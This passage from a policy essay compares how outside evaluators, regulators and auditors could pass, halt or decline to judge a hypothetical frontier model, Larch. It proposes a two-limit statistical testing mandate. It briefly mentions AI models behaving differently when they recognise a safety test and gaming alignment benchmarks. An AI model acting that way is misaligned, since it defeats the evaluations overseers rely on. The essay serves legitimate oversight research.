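The Commission's powers also apply mainly after a release. The Act doesn't require a company to get the Commission's approval before it sells a general-purpose model, and it generally doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on the market. Larch's weeks of in-house use might therefore fall outside the Commission's powers, although the Act can treat some internal uses as equivalent to a market release. A recall does little good if the danger is that thieves have already copied the model. If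 Larch were free to download, the Commission could end its official distribution but couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

The Act also doesn't let the Commission certify Larch as safe. The Commission comes closest when a company under investigation offers to reduce a risk. It can then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The declaration closes only that case, on those terms, and doesn't mean that the Commission has checked the rest of the model.

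### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The EU has also come closer than California or New York to requiring outside evaluation. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, drafted by independent experts. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

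Companies that accept the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their systemic-risk models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. They can also do without external evaluators if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

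The second exception may matter a lot because there are so few evaluators. Suppose Larch's maker issues a public call in July, when the only two suitable organisations are busy with other companies. The company can launch in September without an outside test, provided it takes the missing evidence into account. An unscrupulous company might also offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, though the AI Office could ask why nobody had applied.

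The code provides for both verdicts. A company must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and may proceed only if its model meets them. If the model doesn't, the company must take steps that can include holding it back or recalling it. But the company writes the criteria and judges whether the model meets them. The outside evaluator contributes evidence, as it would under a contract with OpenAI, and cannot block the release under the code.

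But the company then has to send the AI Office a report on the model, along with any reports from external evaluators, as far as their confidentiality obligations allow. An evaluator could write that Larch gives novices dangerous help, the company could disagree and launch it, and an official with the power to demand a recall could read both arguments. The confidentiality clause is a weak point because a company could negotiate a contract that keeps the most damaging material out of the evaluator's report. The Commission could use its own powers to ask for that material, but only if it knew the material existed.

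A company that rejects the code, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act requires it to evaluate its models and document adversarial testing, but does not clearly require it to hire outside evaluators. The duty to use them therefore comes mostly from the code, which is voluntary.

The table lists each body's formal powers over a frontier model as of December 2026. "Certify" means to formally declare a model safe enough.

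| Body | May publish | May certify | May delay a release | May prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Selected results | No | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, subject to any agreement with the company | No | No | No |
| US reviewers under the June 2026 order | Unclear; framework confidential, benchmarks classified | No known power | Up to 30 days, if the company takes part | No |
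| External auditors under the White House accord | Depends on the contract | No; may report that controls work | Not unless the contract allows it | No |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Yes, through enforcement cases | No | No | No; can seek fines |
| New York's oversight office, from January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No |
| External evaluators under the EU code | Yes, subject to confidentiality | No | No | No |
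| European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes, subject to confidentiality | No | No routine approval before release; can restrict sale | Yes, by requiring withdrawal or recall |

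## How do other fields let an examiner pass, fail or decline to judge?

Financial auditors and drug regulators can both fail what they examine, and in both fields a company that supplies too little evidence does not pass by default. Independent committees can recommend stopping a clinical trial early, using statistical limits that they and the company agree on before anyone sees the results. AI evaluators could copy the wording of these arrangements fairly easily, but they would have more trouble reproducing what makes them work, such as shared accounting standards, outcomes that a statistician can count, and laws against selling an unapproved product. Aviation had most of those advantages, but the US regulator still let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes killed 346 people.

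### Four opinions on a company's accounts

A company's managers write its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 3105* (2017) requires the auditor either to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole or to state that it can't. The companion standard, *AS 3101*, covers clean opinions. The table also shows whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, accepts accounts with each opinion.

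| Opinion | Meaning | Example | Does the SEC accept the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | No significant errors or gaps | Yes |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair "except for" a stated problem or gap in the evidence | The company left some leases off its balance sheet | No, apart from rare waivers |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | The company valued its property by appraisal instead of cost, and ignored deferred taxes | No |
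| Disclaimer | The auditor could not do enough work to form an opinion | The company never counted its stock, and the auditor had no other way to check it | No |

Whether an error leads to a qualified or an adverse opinion depends on its size, its importance to that company and how much of the accounts it affects. The IAASB's international standard, *ISA 705 (Revised)*, has the same three alternatives to a clean opinion.

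Auditors, unlike AI evaluators, have rules that make it hard to obscure a bad verdict. A qualified opinion must contain the word "except" or "exception", because the PCAOB considers phrases such as "subject to" too weak. An auditor who believes the accounts are wrong can't avoid saying so by issuing a disclaimer. An auditor who issues a disclaimer can't list the checks it completed or vouch for individual items, since readers might take that as a partial pass.

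The PCAOB also distinguishes evidence that doesn't exist yet from evidence that managers have withheld. If a company is being sued, for example, nobody can know the result until the case ends, but the auditor can still give a clean opinion if the evidence available now supports the managers' estimate. If the evidence exists and the managers won't hand it over, the auditor should consider a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. When a client significantly restricts the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

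An AI evaluator could use the same distinction. Nobody can know whether a criminal will one day misuse Larch, so that gap alone need not prevent an opinion on its maker's risk report. But the company knows what its monitors recorded while its engineers used the model. If it refused to share those records, an evaluator working under audit rules would ordinarily have to disclaim an opinion. Apollo Research has a right to list the questions it could not assess at OpenAI, but a financial auditor must explain what it could not check and how that affects its opinion.

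### Why might an auditor rarely need to fail anyone?

An adverse opinion makes a company's filing defective but does not shut the company down. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), an annual report with an adverse opinion, a disclaimer or an "except for" opinion doesn't satisfy the agency's rules and counts as late. The company can then lose access to simplified forms for selling securities to investors and issuing shares to employees.

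A company has a strong reason to fix its accounts before the auditor signs. If an auditor warns a company in February that it has left $400 million of leases off its balance sheet, the company can add the leases and get a clean opinion, or keep its version and file accounts that the SEC won't accept. Most companies would add the leases. Investors would then see a clean opinion and might never learn about the dispute.

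Adverse opinions can therefore be rare either because the threat of one works or because auditors lack the courage to give one, and readers can't tell which from the published opinions. Anthropic's corrections before METR's 2025 review came out left readers with a similar problem.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen could have given any of the four opinions when it audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had helped design some of what it then audited, and a harsh opinion would have put its income from both services at risk. Heavy penalties for the audited company can make this problem worse, because they give the company more reason to resent the auditor.

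Auditors also have milder warnings that leave the filing valid. The SEC accepts accounts in which the auditor reports "substantial doubt" that the company can stay in business, if the company discloses its difficulties and a viable plan for surviving the next 12 months. The auditor can't use conditional language in this warning. An auditor can also give an adverse opinion on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate, and still find that the accounts are fair. Auditing internal controls is the closest match to what the external auditors in the White House accord will do, which is assess whether AI companies' controls work.

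AI evaluators could adopt the four opinions, with a rule for when to use each, without waiting for better science. But an accountant can check the treatment of a lease against a detailed accounting standard, while evaluators have no comparable standard for when a company may call a risk "very low". Also, no American regulator rejects an AI company's risk report because of an evaluator's adverse opinion. Finally, accounts describe a year that has ended, whereas Larch's maker could change the model a week after the evaluator signed.

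An audit opinion also covers less than many readers assume. It addresses whether the accounts are fair, not whether the business is sound. An unqualified opinion on Larch's risk report would mean only that the report described the risk fairly, even if the risk was too high for Larch to be safe enough.

### Who can stop a clinical trial?

The sponsor of a clinical trial, usually the company developing the drug, normally shouldn't see how the treated and untreated patients compare until the trial ends, because early results could influence how it runs the rest. Someone still has to notice if the drug is killing people, so many trials have a data monitoring committee of outside experts who see the comparison as it builds up. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides, describes a typical committee as three to nine members who meet once or twice a year.

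A clinical trial's data monitoring committee works under a written charter. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that the charter list the questions the committee will address and the recommendations it can make. The committee may advise the sponsor to continue the trial, change it, pause it until an uncertainty is resolved, or stop it. It usually advises continuing.

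The sponsor generally chooses the members and pays them for this work, but they should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. A similar rule would be awkward in AI safety because many of the most knowledgeable people have strong views about how dangerous the models are.

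A committee can recommend stopping a trial for three main reasons. The drug may be doing so much good that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo, or it may be doing harm. The trial may also be futile, meaning it has little chance of showing a benefit even if it runs to the end.

Committees need special limits for benefit because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Statisticians commonly measure the difference between two groups with a test statistic, which is the difference divided by the variation expected from chance. If the drug does nothing, a single check has a 5% chance of giving a value beyond 1.96 in either direction. If the committee makes five equally spaced checks and uses 1.96 every time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14.2%, according to the University of Washington slides.

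The O'Brien-Fleming method brings the overall chance back to 5% by demanding much stronger evidence early on. For five checks, the limit at check number i is:

4.562 ÷ √i

Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients, half on a new heart drug and half on a placebo, and the committee checks the deaths after every 200 patients. At the second check, the limit is 4.562 ÷ 1.414 = 3.23. The death counts below are invented.

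| Check | Patients so far | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on the placebo | Test statistic | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 22 | 2.31 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 38 | 2.56 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 600 | 30 | 54 | 2.82 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 800 | | | | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1,000 | | | | 2.04 |

At the first check, more than twice as many people have died on the placebo as on the treatment, but the committee continues the trial because a difference in such a small group could easily be due to chance. At the third check, the statistic passes the limit and the committee can recommend stopping for benefit.

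Teaching material from the University of Athens shows that a trial with these five checks needs less than 3% more patients than one with a single analysis at the end. Pocock's method instead uses a limit of 2.41 at every check. It would have stopped this trial at the second check, but it requires about 21% more patients if the trial runs to the end.

The committee usually needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If 22 of the first 200 patients had died on the drug and 10 on the placebo, it might have recommended stopping at once, although the same gap in the drug's favour was far too small to justify stopping for benefit. The main danger in stopping for futility is giving up on a drug that works, so the committee considers how likely that mistake is.

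Under the FDA's 2006 guidance, which the 2024 draft would replace, the limits are advisory. A committee can let a trial continue past a limit for benefit if, for example, new side effects make it unclear whether the benefits outweigh the risks. But if it stops for benefit before reaching a limit, it can no longer guarantee a 5% chance of a false positive. The sponsor and the committee should therefore agree on the plan before the committee starts reviewing results. They can't foresee every kind of harm, so the committee also watches for harms the plan doesn't list.

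### Why do sponsors listen?

A data monitoring committee has no more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, since it can only make recommendations to the sponsor, which decides whether to accept them. But according to the University of Washington slides, sponsors almost always accept its recommendations.

FDA oversight probably helps explain this. Under the rules the agency describes, a sponsor must investigate a safety problem behind the committee's advice and report it if the drug may have caused serious and unexpected harm. The agency can also ask for the committee's records after the trial. A sponsor that ignored a warning would later need the same agency's permission to sell the drug, whereas an American AI company that ignored its safety staff could release the model without anyone's permission.

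The committee also has information that the sponsor lacks, whereas an AI evaluator usually knows less than the company.

AI evaluators could still borrow the practice of fixing limits in advance. Suppose Larch's maker adjusts its filter and retests it until it passes. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an inadequate filter, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five tests does so is:

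1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

Requiring the company to report all five tests, with a stricter limit for each, would prevent it from passing just by trying repeatedly. An evaluator could also require less proof to pause Larch than to clear it, as trial committees require less proof of harm than of benefit.

These methods suit outcomes that an evaluator can count, such as workable plans in an uplift study or dangerous questions that get past a filter, but not rare catastrophes such as pandemics, because no one can run a trial that gives Larch to only half the world and compares the number of pandemics in each half.

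### Drug approval and the burden of proof

A company generally can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the company has to supply the evidence. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency must refuse a drug if the tests show it is unsafe, if they don't show it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to decide. The company also needs substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works.

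An inconclusive result therefore keeps the drug off the market. The FDA normally sends the company a letter listing the application's problems, and the company can do more work and resubmit it. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have had to wait to release GPT-5.5 until the UK AI Security Institute had checked the final safeguards.

A company that wants to start testing a new drug on people has to send its plans to the FDA and generally wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. The reviewers under Trump's June 2026 order on AI also get 30 days, but they can't put anything on hold.

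A legislature could put the burden of proof on AI developers in the same way, without waiting for evaluation science to improve. The FDA's test of safety would be harder to copy. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses and weighs its benefits against its risks for the patients it would treat, but a general-purpose model such as Larch might help someone prepare a tax return, develop a vaccine or make a virus. An AI model might also behave differently because it recognises a safety test, which a patient's body doesn't do.

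Drug trials also miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the rule of three shows only that its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The FDA can tolerate this because it monitors drugs after approval and can withdraw them if problems emerge. Side effects usually harm people one at a time, so the FDA can act on early cases to protect later patients. If the first serious misuse of Larch started a pandemic, it would be too late to prevent the harm by withdrawing the model.

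A drug's active ingredient also stays the same after approval, and its maker needs the FDA's agreement before making major changes to the manufacturing process. AI companies update their models often. The FDA has already faced this problem with medical devices that contain AI. BioWorld's *FDA finalizes predetermined change control plans* (2024) reported that the agency had finished its guidance on plans for changing such devices. A manufacturer can describe future changes in its original application and, if the FDA agrees, make them later without applying again. This works for changes the manufacturer can predict and test, so it wouldn't cover an update that unexpectedly made Larch much better at biology.

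### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency has long delegated some of this work to manufacturers' employees, who know the aircraft well. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests when they checked the company's work.

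According to Brundage and colleagues, the FAA delegated more and more certification work until Boeing itself was certifying 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX. One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

Internal surveys found that 39% of the representatives felt "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often put Boeing's timetable first and overruled technical experts who raised concerns. Brundage and colleagues report that an internal investigation later described "an environment of mistrust".

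The US House transportation committee investigated the aircraft's certification and published its report in September 2020. It concluded that the representatives had a conflict of interest and that some had failed to pass important information to the FAA. In one case, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Several representatives knew about this but did not tell the FAA.

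The survey figures don't prove that fear kept those particular people quiet, since they may not have realised how much the simulator result mattered. A representative had the formal power to give a verdict of "fail" by withholding approval. Someone with proof that MCAS would bring down an aircraft would probably have used that power, but it was much harder to hold up Boeing's most important new product over one worrying simulator session. Safety staff at AI companies face the same difficulty when their evidence is middling.

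In 2020, Congress limited manufacturers' certification of their own safety-critical systems and strengthened protections for whistleblowers, but it still let the FAA delegate work to manufacturers. An agency that takes work back from a company needs people who understand it, and government agencies struggle to match private salaries. Commercial flying had also become extremely safe during decades of delegation, so the practice isn't always dangerous. It became more dangerous as the FAA handed over more of the critical decisions and understood less about them.

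Aviation had detailed technical standards, legal force and a long record of accidents to learn from. Giving AI evaluators all three would not be enough if they still answered to the company's managers.

It also would not help if examiners approved a version that the company then changed. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during flight testing, late in the aircraft's development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but that key certification engineers said they did not.

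## What would a mandate that can return either verdict contain?

A mandate that allows either verdict needs a stated limit on risk, enough testing to show which side of the limit a model falls on, and a right to publish the result. Someone must also have a duty to act on the verdict, and the company can't pick and pay the evaluator. None of the main proposals for better AI evaluations includes all of these terms. Most would make evaluators better informed or more independent, but don't specify which verdicts they may reach.

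### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much a reader can rely on them. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors.

At AAL-1, roughly the best that anyone achieves today, Larch's auditor would look mainly at the model itself and take many of the company's statements on trust. It could still reach an adverse verdict, because if its testers got a workable recipe for a virus out of Larch, the company's honesty about everything else would hardly matter. A favourable verdict would depend much more on the company's honesty, for instance about whether every customer's questions go through the filter.

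An AAL-2 auditor would see more non-public information and examine risks across the company. It could check the filter's records itself and find out what Larch did while the engineers used it, so a favourable verdict could cover in-house use as well as public sale. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to aim for this level soon.

They consider the top two levels not yet achievable. An AAL-3 auditor would take even less on trust and could assess the full range of the company's systems, procedures and risks. An AAL-4 auditor could also rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

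Moving up the levels therefore adds more support for a verdict of "safe enough" than for "halt", because one well-documented failure can support "halt" even at AAL-1. It also makes "unable to conclude" more precise. An auditor could write that it had enough evidence for an AAL-1 opinion on Larch but not for an AAL-2 opinion.

But an assurance level measures how sure the auditor is, not how dangerous the model is. An AAL-4 audit might show almost beyond doubt that Larch had a one-in-fifty chance of causing a disaster, and someone would still have to decide whether that was too high. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a company against its own safety policies, the law and industry best practices. They acknowledge that this works only if those standards are meaningful and companies have strong reasons to meet them.

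They would also let auditors choose their own metrics and criteria, so an auditor could object that Larch's maker had set too low a standard for its filter. The audit report would make recommendations, which could include ending sales of Larch. The company could ignore that recommendation unless a regulator had the power to intervene.

People may read too much into any favourable verdict. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For example, Larch's maker might cite its certificate in court after a disaster, and its customers might have stopped asking questions long before.

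Brundage and colleagues reduce this risk by attaching conditions to each conclusion and cancelling the conclusion when a condition no longer holds. If Larch passes in March and its maker retrains it in April, the pass ends in April. This works better against outdated verdicts than against careless readers, who will remember that Larch passed and forget the conditions. But an evaluator wouldn't protect those readers by refusing to pass anything, since many people probably assume that someone has already approved any product on sale.

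### Independence by checklist

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Its full title calls its requirements "minimum operating conditions". Two are that the company did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed its potential conflicts of interest.

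Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist misses many of the conflicts of interest that matter. Evaluators use it to report whether anyone on the evaluation also currently works for the company or a direct competitor. They can truthfully answer "no" about someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month.

This has already happened. One person on METR's study of Anthropic's pace of progress was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR still answered "no" to the question. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the earlier job did not appear in that report's checklist. Neither example shows that anyone softened a verdict, but readers would want to know about both connections.

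Other fields have rules that an evaluators' standard could copy. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to an affected company discuss a guideline, but not vote on the recommendations related to those ties. Under a similar rule, a former engineer from Larch's maker could show the evaluators where to look for problems but take no part in the verdict. The team would keep the engineer's knowledge, which a complete ban would lose.

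Fixing all of this would make verdicts more believable, but it would not expand the set of verdicts an evaluator can return. Transluce plans to use the AEF-1 checklist to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, which include a ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Documenting the ban can help readers notice it but does not remove it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, goes further. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors and to be able to speak to the board promptly and without a filter. They would let companies redact only temporarily, and only to protect things like security, privacy and intellectual property.

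The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. An evaluator with these terms could publish a "halt" verdict on Larch and expect to stay in business. But the letter does not specify how dangerous a model must be to deserve that verdict, and it does not require anyone to respond.

### Putting the evidence in public

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) focus on what evaluators report. They scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, on how fully each explained its own circumstances, from 0 for no explanation to 2 for a full one.

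The reports did reasonably well on what the evaluators had tested, averaging 1.25. They averaged only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid, about which 17 of the 20 gave no information. Some of these omissions are probably innocent, because a company testing its own model may think it obvious who chose and paid the testers.

An audit card would fill these gaps with standard entries on who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. It would also state the evaluation's assumptions and limits, and what would make its findings obsolete. The card would be especially useful when the verdict is inconclusive, because readers could see whether Larch's evaluator ran out of time, lacked access or faced a question that nobody can answer yet.

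But Staufer and colleagues graded disclosure, not quality, so a report that openly justified having no outside review would get full marks for that entry. A good card could likewise describe a contract that ruled out "halt", but it would be more useful if it also listed the verdicts the evaluator could have issued.

METR has published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of frontier AI. In keeping with METR's stated purpose, the proposal focuses on giving people evidence and leaves them to judge between "safe enough" and "halt". METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so its evidence can reach officials with the power to demand a recall.

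There is a good argument for working in this order. Cotra thinks nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgements. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If so, an evaluator who certified today that a model would not escape human control would mostly be guessing.

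The argument is weaker for adverse verdicts and for harms that evaluators can count, such as dangerous questions that get through a filter. Even though the science was unsettled, METR could write that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold because Anthropic had written one down.

| Proposal | "Safe enough" | "Halt" | "Unable to conclude" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Yes, if a standard exists to compare with | As a recommendation | Yes |
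| AEF-1 | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract; disclosures help explain it |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Evaluator could publish it, but no bar | Evaluator could publish it, but nobody must act | Yes |
| Audit Cards | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract; the card explains why |
| METR's proposal | Left to readers | Left to readers | Yes, in METR's practice |

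### A rule with two limits

A mandate for Larch could combine the best parts of these proposals and add what they leave out, starting with a bar. Suppose the evaluator writes a set of dangerous biology questions and counts a failure each time Larch, with its filter on, gives real help. The mandate fixes two limits before testing starts:

- Larch passes if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is at most 1%.
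- The verdict is "halt" if the 95% lower bound is above 5%.
- Any other result is inconclusive.

The evaluator can test each verdict by calculating how unlikely the result would be at a given failure rate. A pass requires at most a 5% chance of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were 1%. A "halt" requires less than a 5% chance of seeing so many if the true rate were 5%.

With 100 independent trials, a "halt" verdict requires at least ten failures. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would fail ten or more times only 2.8% of the time. Nine failures are not enough, because the same model would fail nine or more times 6.3% of the time. No result can be a pass, because even if Larch never fails, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would also have no failures 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time.

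With 300 trials, the chance of a clean run at 1% falls to 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%, so Larch passes if it never fails. A single failure makes the result inconclusive. The limit for "halt" comes from adding up the chances of every result at least as bad, if the true rate is 5%:

P(k or more failures) = Σ C(300, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95³⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from k to 300

Here C(300, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 300 trials fail. The sum is 7.8% for k = 21 and 4.9% for k = 22, so a "halt" verdict requires 22 failures.

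| Independent trials | Pass | Inconclusive | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Impossible | 0 to 9 failures | 10 or more |
| 300 | 0 failures | 1 to 21 failures | 22 or more |

Larch could not pass with fewer than 299 trials, so a contract that paid for only 100 would rule out "pass" even if its wording allowed that verdict. A tight budget would not rule out "halt" in the same way, since two failures in two trials would be enough, but it would make a dangerous model easier to miss. If Larch's true failure rate were one in ten, the evaluator would reach "halt" about 95% of the time with 300 trials, but only 55% with 100.

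The trials also have to be independent. The 300 prompts in the earlier example came from twelve templates and provided only as much evidence as about 88 independent trials, so even a perfect score would be inconclusive.

### Will every answer be "inconclusive"?

Critics of a three-way rule can fairly object that evaluators would nearly always return the middle verdict. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the 300-trial test about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). A model with a rate of 0.5% is also within the 1% limit, but it passes only 22% of the time.

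More trials would help. With 1,000 trials, Larch could fail up to four times and still pass. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would then pass more than 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 44% of the time. Automated questions are cheap enough to make this practical, though the evaluator also needs experts to judge the difficult answers.

The company will be tempted to ask for extra trials only after a disappointing result. Suppose Larch fails once in 300 trials, and its maker requests another 173, which produce no failures. One failure in 473 would have been a pass if everyone had agreed on 473 trials at the start. But if the evaluator passes a model with no failures in 300 trials and also allows this second chance, a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes 7.5% of the time, up from 4.9%. The mandate can allow a second round if it sets stricter limits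 in advance to account for the extra chance to pass.

More testing won't always produce a verdict. If Larch's true failure rate is 3%, a million trials would place it firmly between the two limits, and the evaluator would still have to report "inconclusive" under the rule. That's a poor name for the result, because the evaluator would know the failure rate very well. A better mandate would separate "between the limits" from "unable to conclude" and attach a consequence to each. If the rate is between the limits, for example, the company might sell Larch only to vetted laboratories while it improves the filter.

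In the second case, the consequence should depend on why the evaluator couldn't reach a conclusion. If Larch's maker withheld records, as some audit clients do, the release should wait until the company hands them over. Otherwise a company that expected a bad verdict could get an inconclusive one by withholding them. If the evaluator was short of time, the mandate could grant a fixed extension. The evaluator should also have to say what evidence would settle the question, so that it can't use "inconclusive" to avoid an argument.

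For rare catastrophes, an evaluator may have to answer "unable to conclude" for years. A pass under this rule means only that at most about 1% of questions like the test questions get dangerous help. It does not mean that Larch won't contribute to a pandemic, and a regulator worried about that might set a far lower limit. Meeting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no dangerous help, and the rest of the case for Larch would still have to come from evidence other than tests.

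### Access, time and the right to publish

The evaluator needs the version of Larch that customers will get, along with its filter. It also needs a version that has had no safety training, and permission to fine-tune that version. Evaluators with little information can overestimate a danger as well as miss one, and better access helps prevent both errors. For example, the evaluator might withdraw a worrying finding if it could see that a second filter catches most of what the first one lets through.

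The mandate should start the testing period when the evaluator receives the final version, and restart it for the affected tests if the company changes anything important. Otherwise, an evaluator with a nominal 30 days could spend most of them testing a model that nobody will use. Under this rule, a company that delivers a repaired filter two days before the launch would have to delay the launch or disclose that it launched without a pass.

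A mandate needs separate rules for publishing the verdict and the evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about Anthropic despite heavy redactions. Larch's mandate could guarantee the same by letting the company remove a dangerous recipe or a trade secret, but never the verdict, the level of assurance or a note that evidence is missing.

Readers who see only the verdict still have to take a lot on trust. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure about it. Readers who couldn't see the evidence had no way to judge which interpretation was best. So the full report should also go to somebody outside the company who can understand it, such as a regulator or a second evaluator under the same duty of confidentiality. That person could at least check whether the verdict followed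 from the evidence.

With the two-limit rule, redaction would do less damage. The evaluator could publish "22 failures in 300 trials" without printing the questions or answers. The public would know how bad the result was, and attackers would learn very little.

### Who chooses and pays?

Anthropic agrees that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But it selects its own evaluators. If Larch's maker did the same, it could meet these conditions and still choose an evaluator it expected to be lenient.

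Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. It argues that donations have helped so far but are too small and unpredictable to support the field. It would ask the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies set up, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. That may be the quickest way to start, but voluntary contributors could stop paying if the fund's evaluators began halting their models. A compulsory levy, which only a government could impose, would fix this.

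The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would separate evaluators from companies by handling both accreditation and funding. Such a clearinghouse could assign Larch an accredited evaluator at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, so that the evaluator wouldn't lose its next job over a harsh verdict.

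One objection to a power to halt is that it would attract capture and lawsuits. The more a verdict can cost a company, the more the company will spend to influence it. A single clearinghouse would be an obvious target, since a lobbyist who got one strict evaluator removed from its list would help every developer at once. The clearinghouse should therefore have to publish its reasons before removing an evaluator, and preferably get approval from someone who doesn't work with the industry.

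A lawsuit could frighten a small evaluator even if the evaluator was sure to win. Suppose Larch earns $20 million a week and a halt lasts six weeks. Its maker might claim $120 million from a nonprofit that could not pay a tenth of that. Legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith would reduce the threat, as would a legal defence fund.

A rule fixed in advance also gives the company less to sue about. If Larch's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 22 failures in 300 independent trials would be less than one in a billion, so the company could not plausibly blame bad luck. It could still argue that the questions were unrealistic or that the graders were too strict. The mandate could send that dispute to a second evaluator, who would regrade the answers without knowing the first verdict. Larch would stay off sale for those few days, so a mistaken halt would lose the company sales,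 which is a reason to keep the limit for "halt" well above the limit for a pass.

### Who has to act on the verdict?

Evaluators may not want to decide what happens to a model. UK AISI, for example, describes evaluations as a way to verify companies' claims and encourage them to do better, not to certify models. Biologists who are excellent at testing Larch might have no wish to close a product that millions of people use. They are also unelected, and the decision involves jobs, medical research and other matters outside their expertise.

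The two-limit rule spares evaluators much of this. They would be responsible for writing good questions, grading the answers properly and comparing the score with the limits. Whoever set the limits would be responsible for deciding how much risk was acceptable. In a democracy, that should ideally be a legislature or a regulator. Until one sets them, a company could publish its own limits before the tests, and outsiders could at least complain if those limits were too lax.

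A named person would then have to act on the verdict. Larch's mandate might require the chief executive to suspend sales within 24 hours of a "halt" verdict and to tell the board, the evaluator and the public. If the chief executive could override the verdict by giving reasons, "halt" would again be a recommendation, though a hard one to ignore. A stronger version would let only the board's safety committee lift the suspension, after it had read the unredacted report and published its reasons.

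A company could agree to all of this by contract now, but it could leave when the contract ended. Preventing that would require a law, with a regulator who can enforce the suspension and a court that can review it.

The named person also needs instructions for when the evaluator returns no verdict. Under the White House accord, the companies have promised to hire auditors but have set no date for them to finish. If Larch's evaluator misses its deadline, the mandate could let the chief executive extend the tests once, then require the safety committee to decide. Otherwise an unfinished evaluation would have the same effect as a pass.
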